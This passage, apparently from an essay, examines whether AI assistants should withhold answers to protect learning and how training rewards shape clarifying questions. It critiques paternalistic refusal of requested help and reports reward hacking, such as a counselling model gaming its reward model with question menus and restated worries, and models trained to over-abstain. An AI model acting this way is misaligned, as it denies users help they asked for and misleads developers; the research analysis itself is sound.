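
The gap was largest on questions about finding errors. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the typical programmer with AI. Some of these errors taught people about the library. For example, Python displays a warning if a programmer starts one of Trio's operations but forgets to make the program wait for it, and the quiz tested that idea. Shen and Tamkin suggest that people learned by fixing such errors themselves.

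They then watched the screen recordings and sorted people in the AI group by how they had used the assistant:

| How people used the assistant | People | Average minutes | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began with a question or two, then handed over all the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 22 | 65% |
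| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

The groups are tiny, and people chose how to use the assistant. Those who asked for explanations may already have been more curious or more skilled, so the table can't show that asking caused the higher scores.

Still, the study gives reasons to doubt that holding back is the only way to protect learning. The two people with the highest scores started with a completion, as did those who had the assistant write everything, but then asked questions until they understood the code. The people with the lowest scores kept working on their own code and had the assistant fix the problems. The assistant gave them only partial help, but it did the part that would have taught them most.

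People who typed out the assistant's code scored about the same as people who pasted it in, so a rule that made users retype an answer would slow them down without teaching them much.

The session took about an hour, and the quiz came straight after the tasks, so the study can't show how much the programmers remembered a month later. They also had less reason to learn Trio than if their jobs had depended on it.

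### Later evidence for and against

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports a similar pattern across controlled experiments, which have repeatedly found that AI can improve people's immediate performance while leaving their later unaided ability the same or worse. The outcome varies a lot with how the interaction is designed. The paper cautions that current evidence doesn't prove AI is eroding learning at scale.

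*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes an experiment in which people solved logic puzzles alone, then with AI available on request, then alone again. Those who requested AI did worse in the last phase, but AI use may not be the reason, since people who struggle with puzzles may be more likely to ask for help. People also requested AI more when access cost them less, which suggests that designers could change how often people take an answer by adding a small cost.

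*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose practice records showed stronger signs of AI use generally improved more slowly, but this was not the case among those on the rosters of two elite student contests. Among newer users who reached one of these contests, those who had shifted more towards AI-style practice performed better without AI.

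The study's explanation is that some people use AI to supplement practice while others use it to replace practice, and that contests without AI select the first group. This is plausible, but the study was observational, so it can't rule out that strong programmers would have improved anyway. In either case, withholding answers from everyone would also restrict people who use them well.

People can also learn from full explanations. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, 274 people worked on maths problems with help written by ChatGPT, help written by human tutors or no help. Scores rose by 17% with ChatGPT's help and by 1.85% with none. The difference between ChatGPT's help and the tutors' help was not statistically significant. The help included worked solutions, which suggests that seeing the answer does not always prevent learning.

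But students may not study the solutions they receive. FutureEd's *From the Field* describes a June 2026 working paper, *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, as part of growing evidence that students use AI to skip the mental work that leads to learning. It adds that the paper doesn't establish how common this is or how much harm it does.

The Turkish students and the programmers used models that are now old. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, which combines results from many studies, found no significant difference between the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 versions of ChatGPT, but both are far behind current models. A more capable assistant can finish more of a task without the user, and Shen and Tamkin expect agents that need less human involvement to reduce learning further.

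### When the user has asked for the answer

Suppose a user writes, "Write the whole speech. I know I'd learn more by doing it myself, and I don't care." The assistant replies with three questions meant to get them started. The user has decided how to spend their own time, and the assistant has overridden that decision because it thinks they would be better off learning. This is paternalism, which means interfering with someone's choice for their own good.

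A user who asks an assistant to finish a speech probably knows better than the assistant does how much learning to write one matters to them. They may have a sick child, another deadline or no plans to give a speech again. Even without such reasons, adults can choose to remain bad at speechwriting. A teacher who withholds an answer usually knows the student and has a recognised job to do, whereas an assistant that did the same would be applying a policy to strangers who haven't asked to be taught.

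In Shen and Tamkin's study, participants with AI assistance seem to have had some idea of what they were giving up. They rated their own learning lower than participants without it did, and several wrote afterwards that they had been "lazy" or wished they had paid more attention to the library. This weakens the argument for overriding users because they don't realise how little they are learning, though that may be true of some people.

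Withholding help may also fail to make people do the work themselves. In an early trial for the same study, 35% of participants assigned to work without AI used it anyway. In the next trial, which had stricter warnings, about 25% still did. These were paid online workers with little reason to care about learning Trio, but a user who wants a finished speech can also open another assistant. That user would miss the practice and have wasted time on the first assistant.

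This objection applies only when the user has clearly asked for completion, the assistant could provide it, and the only reason not to is the user's own good. An assistant that asks how long the speech should be isn't overriding the user, because it is trying to give them what they want. An assistant that offers two openings to someone who typed "help me with this" isn't overriding them either, because they haven't asked for a finished speech.

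### Consent, goals and second thoughts

A user can agree to restraint beforehand. If they said on Monday, "Only give me hints, even if I ask for more", the assistant follows their instructions by holding back on Thursday. In the Greek myth, Ulysses told his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore him if he begged to be untied near the Sirens. His request made sense because he would have died if they had untied him. Most people practising a speech face no such danger, and if they ask for more help, they are more likely to have changed their plan than to have lost their judgment.

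The assistant therefore needs to tell a lapse from a change of mind. It can ask, "You wanted hints only. Do you still want that, or should I write it now?" The question takes a few seconds to answer and leaves the choice with the user. If they repeat the request, the assistant should write the speech.

A stated learning goal is a weaker reason to withhold help than an agreement with the user about how to help. "I'd like to get better at public speaking" suggests that the user values learning, but it doesn't show that they want every speech to be an exercise. Someone learning French may still want a quick translation of a tax letter. A learning goal is a good reason to offer hints first when the request is vague, but a poor reason to refuse if the user later asks for the whole speech.

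The reply that gives the assistant the most freedom is that users would approve of its restraint if they reflected on it. The programmers who regretted not paying attention are some evidence that such cases exist. But they wrote their comments just after a difficult quiz had reminded them how much they didn't know. If their manager had just praised them for finishing early, they might have endorsed the opposite choice. The assistant also has to predict how a particular user would react, and if the user disagrees, it can always say they haven't reflected enough, so no answer from the user could count against its prediction.

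An assistant that expects a user to regret getting help can still be justified in adding a sentence of advice. "If this will be on your exam, try the first step before you read on" gives the user a reason to reconsider and leaves them free to ignore it.

### A student, a professional and the speech writer

When a 15-year-old asks a maths tutor for the answer to a homework problem, the tutor should give hints instead, as GPT Tutor did, if the school provides it and has configured it that way. The school set the homework so that students would practise, and has the authority to decide how they do it. The student hasn't personally consented, but the decision isn't theirs alone. This reasoning doesn't apply to an adult who is teaching themselves maths with a general assistant. They may want the answer to check their own work, and may need a full worked solution.

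A programmer has until five o'clock to deliver a feature that uses Trio. They have agreed to no restrictions and mentioned no wish to learn, so only the argument from reflection could support holding back. They might later regret having the assistant write the code if it failed and they couldn't find the error. But that regret is speculative, and they have a definite deadline. In the Trio study, the four people who had the assistant write everything took 19.5 minutes, compared with 23 minutes for people without AI. The assistant should write the code and could add a short explanation of the part most likely to fail. If the employer needs its staff to understand code that affects safety, it can set a rule for them.

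The speech writer, who told the assistant at the start that Ruth's party was a chance to practise, is a harder case. The assistant should begin with comments and perhaps an example of a good opening. The night before the party, the user types, "I've run out of time, just write it." This is a new instruction with a reason behind it, so the assistant should write the speech, using as many of the user's own sentences as it can.

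If the user had given no reason, the assistant could reasonably ask once whether they still wanted to practise, but asking again would be nagging. Checking once is justified because the user can request a full speech at any time but can't forget one after reading it. This doesn't entitle the assistant to decide how the user spends the evening.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic prescribe

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on October 29, 2026, announced a version of the Model Spec organised around five values, including human agency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains this value as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. These abilities can conflict when someone chooses to be given an answer they won't understand.

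The Spec addresses the conflict in a passage that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. OpenAI wants its models to do more than follow instructions literally or seek immediate approval. But it warns that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants undermines their agency and risks paternalism. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can point out that they might regret it. But it must not act as if the user had already changed their mind, however likely it thinks they are to do so. The model can therefore base its advice on what users would endorse on reflection, but must leave the decision to them.

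Under the Spec, as Mowshowitz summarises it, a model should cover the possible meanings of an ambiguous request if it can, and seek clarification as needed. It should also check with the user if they might not endorse the request on reflection, or might want an opportunity that has come up. For Ruth's speech, covering the possible meanings could mean writing two short openings or, less helpfully, two complete speeches.

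According to Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the February 2025 version of the spec made stating assumptions and asking clarifying questions only a "guideline". Guidelines are weak defaults that context can override without an explicit instruction. A professional who has just answered four requests with "yes, just do it" has provided that kind of context.

The new version adds a section on using earlier conversations and memories to understand what people want. Mowshowitz notes that the model should not generalise too far from this history or let it override the details of a request. If an assistant remembers a user joined a speaking club last year, it shouldn't assume this year's wedding toast is also practice.

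Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The email example has this weakness, because reading a warning takes a moment and the user can't take back a sent email. A student who asks for a tenth answer in one evening would be a better test, because the harm builds up gradually and the student may find a tenth warning insulting. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI acknowledges its models don't yet fully follow the Spec, so the published rules are also an unreliable guide to what a user will get.

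In Claude's Constitution, Anthropic emphasizes character and judgement more than rules. It wants Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives, and treats reliance on Claude as acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection, so a user's stated wish to improve matters. During long tasks, Claude should look for ways to ask a question without stopping work, or to make its choices clear and easy to reverse.

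Both companies therefore refer to what a user would think on reflection, but Anthropic uses the idea to judge whether a kind of reliance is healthy, while OpenAI, in its passage on paternalism, uses it as a reason to raise something with the user. For the programmer with a deadline, both approaches lead to finished code. The results could differ for the speech writer who wanted practice and now wants the speech. A model that applied Anthropic's test strictly might keep offering hints because of the earlier goal, although respect for people's own decisions is a reason to write the speech. OpenAI's passage more clearly supports asking once and then doing what the user says.

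### Choosing a mode in advance

Users can avoid much of this guesswork by choosing the kind of help they want before they start, much as LookOut's users could set their own thresholds. Shen and Tamkin mention Study Mode in ChatGPT and the Learning and Explanatory modes in Claude Code. In a study mode, the assistant guides the user with questions and hints before answering. Claude Code's Learning mode leaves some code for the user to write, while its Explanatory mode does the work and explains the choices along the way.

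The three programmers who asked for code and explanations together scored 68% on the quiz. Explanatory mode is similar, but it attaches an explanation to every answer, whether or not the user asked for one. Users may not read those explanations, so they may learn less than the three programmers did.

A study mode lets users consent in advance in a way the assistant can easily recognise. It can also make completion slightly harder to get without forbidding it. If a user has to switch off Study Mode before the assistant will write the speech, they have a moment to think about whether they want that help. The logic-puzzle experiment suggests that a small obstacle like this could reduce how often people ask for answers, although it didn't test study modes. But the students who most want to avoid the work are the least likely to turn the mode on, unless their school does it for them.

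Planning modes help undecided users more than learners. In a planning mode, a coding agent examines the project, proposes a plan, and waits for the user to approve or change it before editing anything. For the slideshow at Ruth's party, the plan might list the tone, the order of the photographs and the guests who will receive it. The user can correct any of these before the agent starts work. But the user may not notice some mistakes in the plan until they see the slides, and approving a sensible plan teaches them little about how to make one.

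Both kinds of mode usually apply to a whole conversation, but a user may want to practise only part of the work. The speech writer might want to struggle with the flood story and not care who writes the sentence that leads into the toast. They can tell the assistant, "Give me comments on the story, and write the transition to the toast yourself."

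## Why rewarding finished answers discourages asking

Assistants usually answer by default, though study and planning modes change this. Training is one explanation for the default. Many training methods score each reply on its own, and a question then looks less complete than an answer. Because training makes high-scoring replies more common, the assistant learns to answer even when it should ask.

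Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, proposed this explanation for models trained on human preferences. Raters who compare single replies never see what the assistant would have done with the answer to its question, so they can't easily judge how useful the question was. Zhang and colleagues offered the idea as speculation ("We speculate"), and the evidence for some of its steps is still thin.

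### A request with three readings

Suppose users who type "help me with this" below the notes for Ruth's speech are equally likely to want a whole speech, an edit of the two paragraphs, or an order for the notes. An assistant that writes the speech satisfies a third of them. If it asks which they want, and its next reply is right 90% of the time, it satisfies nine tenths. Even if the question puts a burden of 0.1 on the user, asking is much better:

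value of answering = 1/3, or about 0.33

value of asking = 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8

The burden would have to reach about 0.57 before answering became the better choice.

A rater who sees only the first reply compares a warm, competent speech with a one-line question. If the rater has no party to go to, nothing about the speech looks wrong, and perhaps seven raters in ten choose it. A common type of reward model turns such choices into scores with this formula:

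probability that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

To predict a 70% preference, the model has to score the speech about 0.85 higher than the question. An assistant trained only to maximise that score would write the speech every time, even though 30% of raters preferred the question and two thirds of users wanted something else.

The example depends on who the rater is. Someone who had typed the request and wanted an edit would see at once that a whole speech was wrong, and might choose a clarifying question without seeing another turn. Rating single replies is most misleading when raters judge other people's requests, or make up requests they don't really need help with.

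### What raters choose

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) looked for differences between paired replies that predict which one a rater will pick. They used a small neural network to find recurring differences in meaning and a language model to describe each one in words. They then estimated how much each difference changed a reply's chance of being picked, after adjusting for length.

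In HH-RLHF, a widely used dataset of human preferences from Anthropic, raters mildly preferred direct advice to clarifying questions. Giving direct advice instead of asking raised a reply's chance of winning a comparison by 7 percentage points. Expressing uncertainty or deflecting the question lowered that chance by 14 points.

The result is a correlation, so the raters may have disliked something else about the replies that asked. Movva and colleagues point out that a model can still learn from it. They worry that a model trained on this data will learn to avoid any sign of uncertainty, even though the raters may have wanted an answer only where one was possible.

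Raters don't always choose the most finished reply. In another dataset, when users asked for drafted text, raters on average leaned towards an outline or formal template over prose, though they disagreed widely. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) quotes a rater who slightly preferred a reply because it "asks questions in a considerate way".

The instructions given to raters can also discourage asking. Under the guidelines in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), raters should mark a reply as much better if it follows all the instructions and the other reply doesn't. If the request is "write a speech for Ruth's party", a reply that only asks how long the speech should be hasn't followed the instruction yet, so a rater who applied the rule literally would have to prefer a reply with a speech of any length.

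A dataset may also contain too few clarifying questions for a model to learn anything about them. If both replies in every pair answer directly, raters cannot choose a question.

### What preference training changes

In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) trained Mistral 7B, a small open model, first on example conversations and then on UltraFeedback, a synthetic preference dataset. At ten points in each stage, they had the model write the supporter's turns in existing emotional support conversations. They then compared where the model and the human supporter clarified, asked a follow-up question or acknowledged what the person had said.

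This agreement showed no clear change during training on example conversations but fell steadily during preference training. The preference data may explain why. In UltraFeedback, 13.8% of preferred replies contained a question, compared with 18.4% of rejected ones. However, this count includes every kind of question, so "Would you like another example?" counts the same as a useful request for a missing detail.

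Preference training made the timing of the model's questions less human, but the experiment gives little sign that it removed clarifying questions, which were already rare. The version trained only on examples asked them in 0.47% of its turns, compared with 0.93% for the version with preference training and about 3% for human supporters. Follow-up questions fell from 20% to 16% with preference training, but the margins of error overlap in both comparisons between the two models. In a further test on models trained with human preferences, the three behaviours became 7 to 12% less frequent on average, depending on the training method.

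### Reward models and AI judges

A reward model can hide disagreements that arise because raters read a request differently. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied two datasets in which several people had rated each pair of replies. Raters' preferences diverged in 39% of pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other, and about a fifth of these cases involved an underspecified request. In one such case, a user told the assistant to pretend to be a database server. One reply described the server, while the other imitated its command line and waited for input.

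Standard reward models gave the winning reply about as large a lead in pairs of replies that raters disagreed about as in pairs where they agreed. An even split between raters can be a sign that the assistant should ask the user a question, but a single score for each reply doesn't preserve that split.

The team also had a language model judge replies to underspecified requests. It gave clarifying questions an average of 6.94 out of 10 and gave replies that covered several readings 8.48. The team then looked at some of the most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark scored by an AI judge. In six underspecified cases, one of the assistants had asked for clarification, and its reply lost in five of them.

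Six cases are very few. In the larger comparison, the competing replies covered several readings, which can be better than asking when the answers are short, so it doesn't show that the judge rates a guess at one reading above a question. Both tests also used AI judges rather than reward models trained on raters' choices, so they support the claim about reward models only indirectly.

Even a score designed to encourage questions can accidentally discourage them. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026), a benchmark on handling ambiguity, penalises irrelevant questions. It keeps the penalty low at the start of a conversation and raises it as the user reveals more, because a fixed penalty would bias models towards making assumptions rather than asking.

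### Tasks with a checkable answer

Training on maths or coding problems with checkable answers can discourage questions even if nobody dislikes being asked. If a correct answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0, a question scores 0, while a guess with even a 1% chance of being right scores 0.01 on average.

If the problems are complete, the model also has no good reason to ask, so it never practises recognising when it should. Wen and colleagues note that developers typically train and test deep research agents on fully specified queries. They found that these agents rarely ask, which fits the argument, but they didn't compare agents trained on different kinds of queries.

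Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, ran a closely related experiment that measured how often models say "I don't know" rather than how often they ask questions. They trained four small models on competition maths problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Every problem included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. Training on solvable problems cut the rate at which models declined unanswerable ones by more than 80% in some cases.

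The researchers then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions, for which only "I don't know" earned a reward. One model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, declined 85% of the unanswerable problems in one test, compared with 8% after the standard training. Its accuracy on school arithmetic problems fell from 90% to 85%. The smallest model hardly learned to decline maths problems.

The experiment is good evidence that rewarding only correct answers can suppress a useful alternative, admitting ignorance, because the behaviour changed when the researchers changed the training mix. It doesn't prove that the same training suppresses questions, because asking continues the task, while admitting ignorance ends it.

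*MultiAgent-OPD* (2026) describes a more extreme case, in which an agent trained with a reward for final answers stopped searching for information. Between steps 300 and 400 of training, the share of test questions for which it did no searching rose from 0.5% to 100%. It produced a final answer 99% of the time, up from 50%, but its accuracy fell from 26% to 22%. Because accuracy fell, this looks more like a training failure than a shortcut that earned the agent more reward.

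Letting the agent ask before it is scored doesn't fully solve the problem. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) examines a reward equal to the value of the final medical decision minus a fixed penalty for each request for information. If an agent makes five requests, the reward doesn't show which one changed the decision. The paper warns that the agent may learn to commit after one question because this keeps the penalty low and works well enough in common cases.

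Adding a small reward for questions may not help either. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) reports giving a trained agent a bonus of 0.1 for moves such as asking for missing information. After 40 more training steps, it made these moves no more often than an agent without the bonus. Prompting an agent to ask made it ask five times as often after a user left something out, but it didn't complete more tasks. The bonus was small and the extra training short, so a larger change might have worked. Still, the result counts against a simple version of the argument, that assistants would start asking as soon as questions were rewarded.

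### Other reasons assistants don't ask

Models probably ask few questions partly because their training text contains few. Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues used a set of example conversations called UltraChat for the first stage of training, and only 11.8% of its samples had a question in any assistant reply. Even before preference training began, their model asked far fewer clarifying questions than people do. Later rewards could then reinforce the habit.

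A company can tell its assistant to answer without asking, and AM-Bench showed that the software around a model can greatly change how often it asks. But models also fail to ask when nobody has discouraged them. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Solving Math Quiz*, gave five reasoning models maths problems with something missing and no other instructions. One problem gave only a bicycle's speed, 20 feet per minute, and no question. On easier problems with the question removed like this, DeepSeek R1 asked for information in 4% of cases, compared with 49% when it was told to ask if it needed to.

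Across all five models, the same instruction raised the rate from about 25% to 50%. The models could ask, but often didn't unless told to. GPT-5.4-mini similarly asked little even at higher reasoning settings. But a prompt can more easily change how often a model asks than teach it when to ask. In *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025), a prompted model asked too many questions on one of two tests. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* reports that prompted models asked about every request or asked vague questions.

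An assistant can't ask about an ambiguity it has missed, but missed ambiguities don't explain every failure to ask. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) finds that models can recognise ambiguous questions and still typically answer more than 95% of them. Claude models were the most likely to ask, but did so for at most about 5% of them.

Raters may choose direct answers because users want them. Suppose 90 of 100 requests are clear and the other ten each have three equally common readings. An assistant that handles every clear request well but never asks questions satisfies about 93 users. One that asks only about the ambiguous requests satisfies 99. A developer could overlook that difference in an average score, and some users would accept it to avoid being questioned. Developers can't tell from a rater's choice of the direct answer whether the rater failed to see the value of asking or preferred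 a quick guess.

Models also differ too much for one incentive to explain all of their behavior. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) scored models on whether they asked useful questions and stopped at the right time. GPT 4.1, which has no separate reasoning stage, came second to Gemini 3.1 Pro. K2-Think V2 often reached the right answer but scored badly because it took too many turns, whereas a model discouraged from asking should take too few.

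To separate these causes, researchers would have to keep the model, requests and instructions the same and change only whether the score includes what happens after the assistant asks a question. Zhang, Knox and Choi's double-turn preferences and the reward comparison in CollabLLM, by Wu and colleagues, both come close to that test.

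## Training assistants on the outcome of the conversation

A clarifying question can be scored fairly only after someone answers it. Zhang and colleagues therefore proposed double-turn preferences, in which the assistant asks a question, a simulated user answers it, and only the assistant's next reply is scored.

They tried this on short factual questions, some of which have several accepted answers because people read them differently. A question about "football", for example, could refer to two sports. Each accepted answer stands for a user with that reading in mind. The method has five steps:

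1. The assistant proposes several clarifying questions and one direct answer.
2. A simulated user for each reading replies to each clarifying question.
3. The assistant gives each of these users a final answer.
4. A clarifying question scores the share of users who end up with the answer they expected. The direct answer scores the share of users it satisfies straight away.
5. If there is a tie, the direct answer wins, which discourages needless questions.

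The winners and losers then become the "chosen" and "rejected" replies for preference training.

Zhang and colleagues trained three small models to ask a question every time and evaluated them mainly by F1, which rises when an assistant finds expected answers and falls when it gives wrong ones. The models scored 32.8 to 36.5 out of 100 with double-turn preferences, and 28.3 to 30.9 when an ordinary reward model ranked the same kind of questions without seeing any answers. They describe the gain as 4 to 5%, and in the detailed results it is 4.4 to 5.6 points.

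Both sets of models always asked, so this comparison shows that looking ahead helps an assistant choose a better question, but not that it helps the assistant decide whether to ask. A version that could choose whether to ask did so 56 to 61% of the time and scored only 24.3 to 29.1. With Llama 2, its decisions matched human judgements about which questions were ambiguous in 54% of cases, compared with 52% for random decisions.

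### How CollabLLM looks ahead

Wu and colleagues apply the same idea to longer conversations. To score a possible reply, they have a simulated user with a hidden goal continue the conversation for a few turns, several times over. The score is an average over these simulated futures:

score of a reply = average of (quality of the final result − length penalty + rating of the interaction)

The quality measure depends on the task. For a document, it is how closely the text matches a published article that the simulated user has in mind. The length penalty grows with how much the user has to read and write, up to a maximum of 1. A language model rates the interaction from 0 to 1. Training then makes high-scoring replies more likely.

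In one example, a user asks for code that splits a text file into words. One reply is complete code that also removes punctuation and common words, which the user didn't request. The other is a question about which method the user prefers. A helpfulness judge that saw only these replies preferred the code. Both replies scored zero when only the immediate result counted, because the code was wrong and the question contained no code. When the next two or three turns also counted, the question scored much higher than the code.

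Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on three tasks. The table compares one of the trained versions with the original model and with the original model instructed to ask questions.

| Task | Measure | Original | Instructed to ask | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a document | Similarity to the target article, out of 100 | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Programming | Solutions that pass the tests | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
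| Competition maths | Correct answers | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |

The paper's average improvement of 18.5% is relative, so the rise from 12.5% to 16.5% in maths counts as a 32% improvement. The interactivity rating rose from 62 to 92 out of 100, much more than the quality of the documents did. The training reward included a similar rating, so the increase partly reflects the model learning what its judge rated highly.

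Wu and colleagues also varied how many future turns the score covered on the document task. Models trained with scores that covered one, two or three future turns produced better documents and had shorter, more interactive conversations than a model trained with the same score components but no future turns. Two turns gave the best balance between benefit and computation. This is good evidence that single-turn rewards limit how well assistants perform, although Wu and colleagues don't report how often each of these models asked a question.

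In the study, 201 people each wrote a blog post, a story or a personal statement with one of the three assistants. The trained assistant raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time spent by 10.4% compared with the original model. One person liked being made to think of "things you never thought of", while another complained of having to repeat information. But everyone had to continue for at least eight turns, even if they were happy with the first draft, which removed the main advantage of an assistant that completes the work immediately.

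### Four ways to reward a question

Simulating whole conversations is expensive, and the final score doesn't show which question helped. Researchers in 2026 tried to reward questions more directly.

Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026), in *When and What to Ask*, introduce AskBench, which removes details from exam questions and keeps a checklist of what is missing. One medical question loses the patient's age, diabetes and high blood pressure. They use similar checklists for training:

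| What the assistant does | Points |
|---|---|
| Answers before the final turn | −2 |
| Asks about nothing on the checklist | −0.8 |
| Asks about some of the missing details | 0.8 |
| Asks about all of them | 1 |
| Answers correctly on the final turn | 1 |
| Answers wrongly on the final turn | −1 |
| Is still asking on the final turn | −2 |

Training raised a small model's accuracy on incomplete questions from 33% to 62%. The share of answers it gave only after obtaining every missing detail rose from 21% to 68%. The accuracy figures deserve some caution because some of the other gains are hard to explain. For example, a second version, which learned to challenge false claims in a request, went from 31% to 78% on a graduate-level science test that its training didn't cover.

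Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning While Asking*, reward the interaction only if the final answer is right, so an assistant can't earn points by asking pleasant questions and then failing. If a correct answer is worth 1 point, the reward for a correct answer after n questions, with at most five allowed, is:

reward = 1 + helpfulness of the questions × (5 − n) / 4

A language model judge rates helpfulness from 0 to 1, and the assistant receives a bonus based on this rating only if it asks a question. A correct answer without any questions earns 1 point. With a rating of 0.6, a correct answer earns 1.6 points after one question and 1.45 after two. Chen and colleagues write that their design rewards direct answers to clear requests, but a correct answer always earns more after one question that the judge finds helpful than after none.

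The model trained on the outcome of the conversation solved 32.7% of the maths problems in a simulated conversation, compared with 22.9% for the best alternative. To see how much the user contributed, the researchers trained another version that answered its own questions. That version solved only 20.8% of the maths problems, but on document writing it scored 41.05 out of 100, compared with 41.36 for the version with a user, so the user's answers made almost no difference there. Rewarding only helpfulness led the model to ask the most questions, and rewarding only brevity cut its maths score to 25.1%.

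In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya and colleagues don't score the repaired software at all during training, because running a programming agent after every set of questions would take too long. They average four scores, and each one blocks a different trick. The last two come from their analysis of which facts matter and which questions users can answer:

- The questions must not ask for something the bug report already contains. Otherwise a model could read that a program failed with exit code 1 and ask what the exit code was.
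- They must differ from each other and from questions about other bugs, or the model would reuse a few templates.
- The user must be able to answer them.
- They should concern the kinds of information that matter most for repairs, such as error messages.

A set of questions that does badly on an early check gets no credit for the later ones. This training produced the small model that matched GPT-5 with fewer questions. Without the third check, the share of bugs the agent fixed fell from 36.8% to 24.4%, barely more than when nobody asked anything.

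*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, from October 2026, uses a simpler reward. The researchers took detailed descriptions of photographs, hid up to 15 details from each, and turned the rest into a request for an image. The assistant questioned a simulated user and then wrote its own description. Its reward was the share of hidden details that the new description contained.

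Training raised this share from 28% to 78% when the assistant could ask one question per hidden detail. When it could ask none, the trained and untrained models both recovered about 14%, so training had improved the assistant's questions rather than its guesses.

In a test with 76 people and 456 rounds, participants tried to recreate a photograph by writing a request and answering questions for as long as they liked. With the trained assistant they answered 2.8 questions per round instead of 4.9, finished about 18% sooner and got closer matches. They read and wrote more words in total, because each question was longer.

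### Needless questions

Several of these models also ask clarifying questions even when nothing is missing. Two existing tests include both clear and unclear requests: Abg-CoQA, which has questions about short passages, and IN3, which has tasks for agents.

| Model | Test | Asked when unclear | Asked when clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Abg-CoQA | 15% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Abg-CoQA | 16% | 10% |
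| CollabLLM, trained from Llama 3.1 8B | Abg-CoQA | 53% | 28% |
| Chen and colleagues' model | Abg-CoQA | 49% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | IN3 | 65% | 0% |
| Zhao and colleagues' model, trained on missing details | IN3 | 94% | 38% |
| Their model trained on false claims | IN3 | 100% | 50% |

If 90 of 100 requests were clear, CollabLLM would at these rates ask about 25 needless questions and five useful ones. The original Llama would ask about nine needless questions and fewer than two useful ones. Both would ask roughly five needless questions for every useful one, so on this test, training made the model ask more often without making it much better at choosing when to ask.

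The IN3 figures are less reliable. The rates for clear requests are all multiples of one eighth, so that part of the test may contain only eight tasks. Still, AskBench's scoring encourages unnecessary questions. It deducts 2 points for an early answer even if the answer is correct, and every request in training has something wrong with it, so the model never practises recognising a request that is ready to answer.

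Zhao and colleagues also counted conversations in which the assistant asked a question after dealing with every item on the checklist. On requests with missing details, the model trained for such requests did this in 3% of conversations, and the model trained on false claims did it in 14%. On requests with false claims, the model trained on false claims did it in 46%.

### How models exploit the rewards

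A reward for holding back can teach a model to hold back when it shouldn't. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) trained a small model to say "I don't know" and explain what was missing when a question had no answer because it left out a number or rested on a false premise. These questions didn't involve unclear intent, but the problem of setting the reward is the same.

The model earned 1 point for correctly answering an answerable question. On an unanswerable one, it earned 0.3 for saying "I don't know" and another 0.7 for correctly identifying what was missing. Without a penalty for wrongly saying "I don't know", the model did so on 36% of answerable questions, and its accuracy on answerable questions was 46%. A 1-point penalty reduced those mistakes to 20% of answerable questions and raised accuracy to 57%.

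A threshold probability explains the change. Suppose the model would get half of the answerable questions right, and can always identify what is missing from the others. If q is the probability that a question is unanswerable, then:

expected reward for answering = 0.5 × (1 − q)

expected reward for "I don't know" = q − penalty × (1 − q)

"I don't know" is the better choice when q is above one third with no penalty, or above 0.6 with a penalty of 1. The penalty also made the model worse on unanswerable questions, of which it declined 68% instead of 82%. No setting in the experiment was best for both kinds of question.

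Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained a model to write a counsellor's next reply, using a reward model based on psychologists' preferences. Its reward kept rising, but its score on a separate counselling test, scored from 1 to 6, peaked at 3.69 and then fell to 3.37. The model had learned to put several questions in one message, offer "either/or" menus, and repeat at length what the patient had just said. When one patient said that all they could do was pray, the model summarised their worries and asked whether they wanted to talk about something else or carry on.

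Rater preferences therefore don't always discourage questions. They can also produce too many, if questions resemble the replies that raters liked.

Baldo and colleagues then scored up to four replies in a conversation with a simulated patient, and the same decline occurred. This multi-turn reward averaged the reward model's scores for each reply, so a model could still do well by writing four replies that each scored highly. It didn't measure whether the conversation had helped. Adding about 15,000 new comparisons to the reward model's training data didn't stop the decline either, because the counselling model found mostly new ways to exploit the reward model.

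Having another language model look for tricks during training and write penalties for them worked better, with a final score of 3.80. But this method penalised "either/or" menus, among other behaviours, on the grounds that they leave the patient to set the direction. That may be right for counselling, but the purpose of offering two openings to a user who can't decide between a toast and a tribute is to let them set the direction.

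### What the rewards leave out

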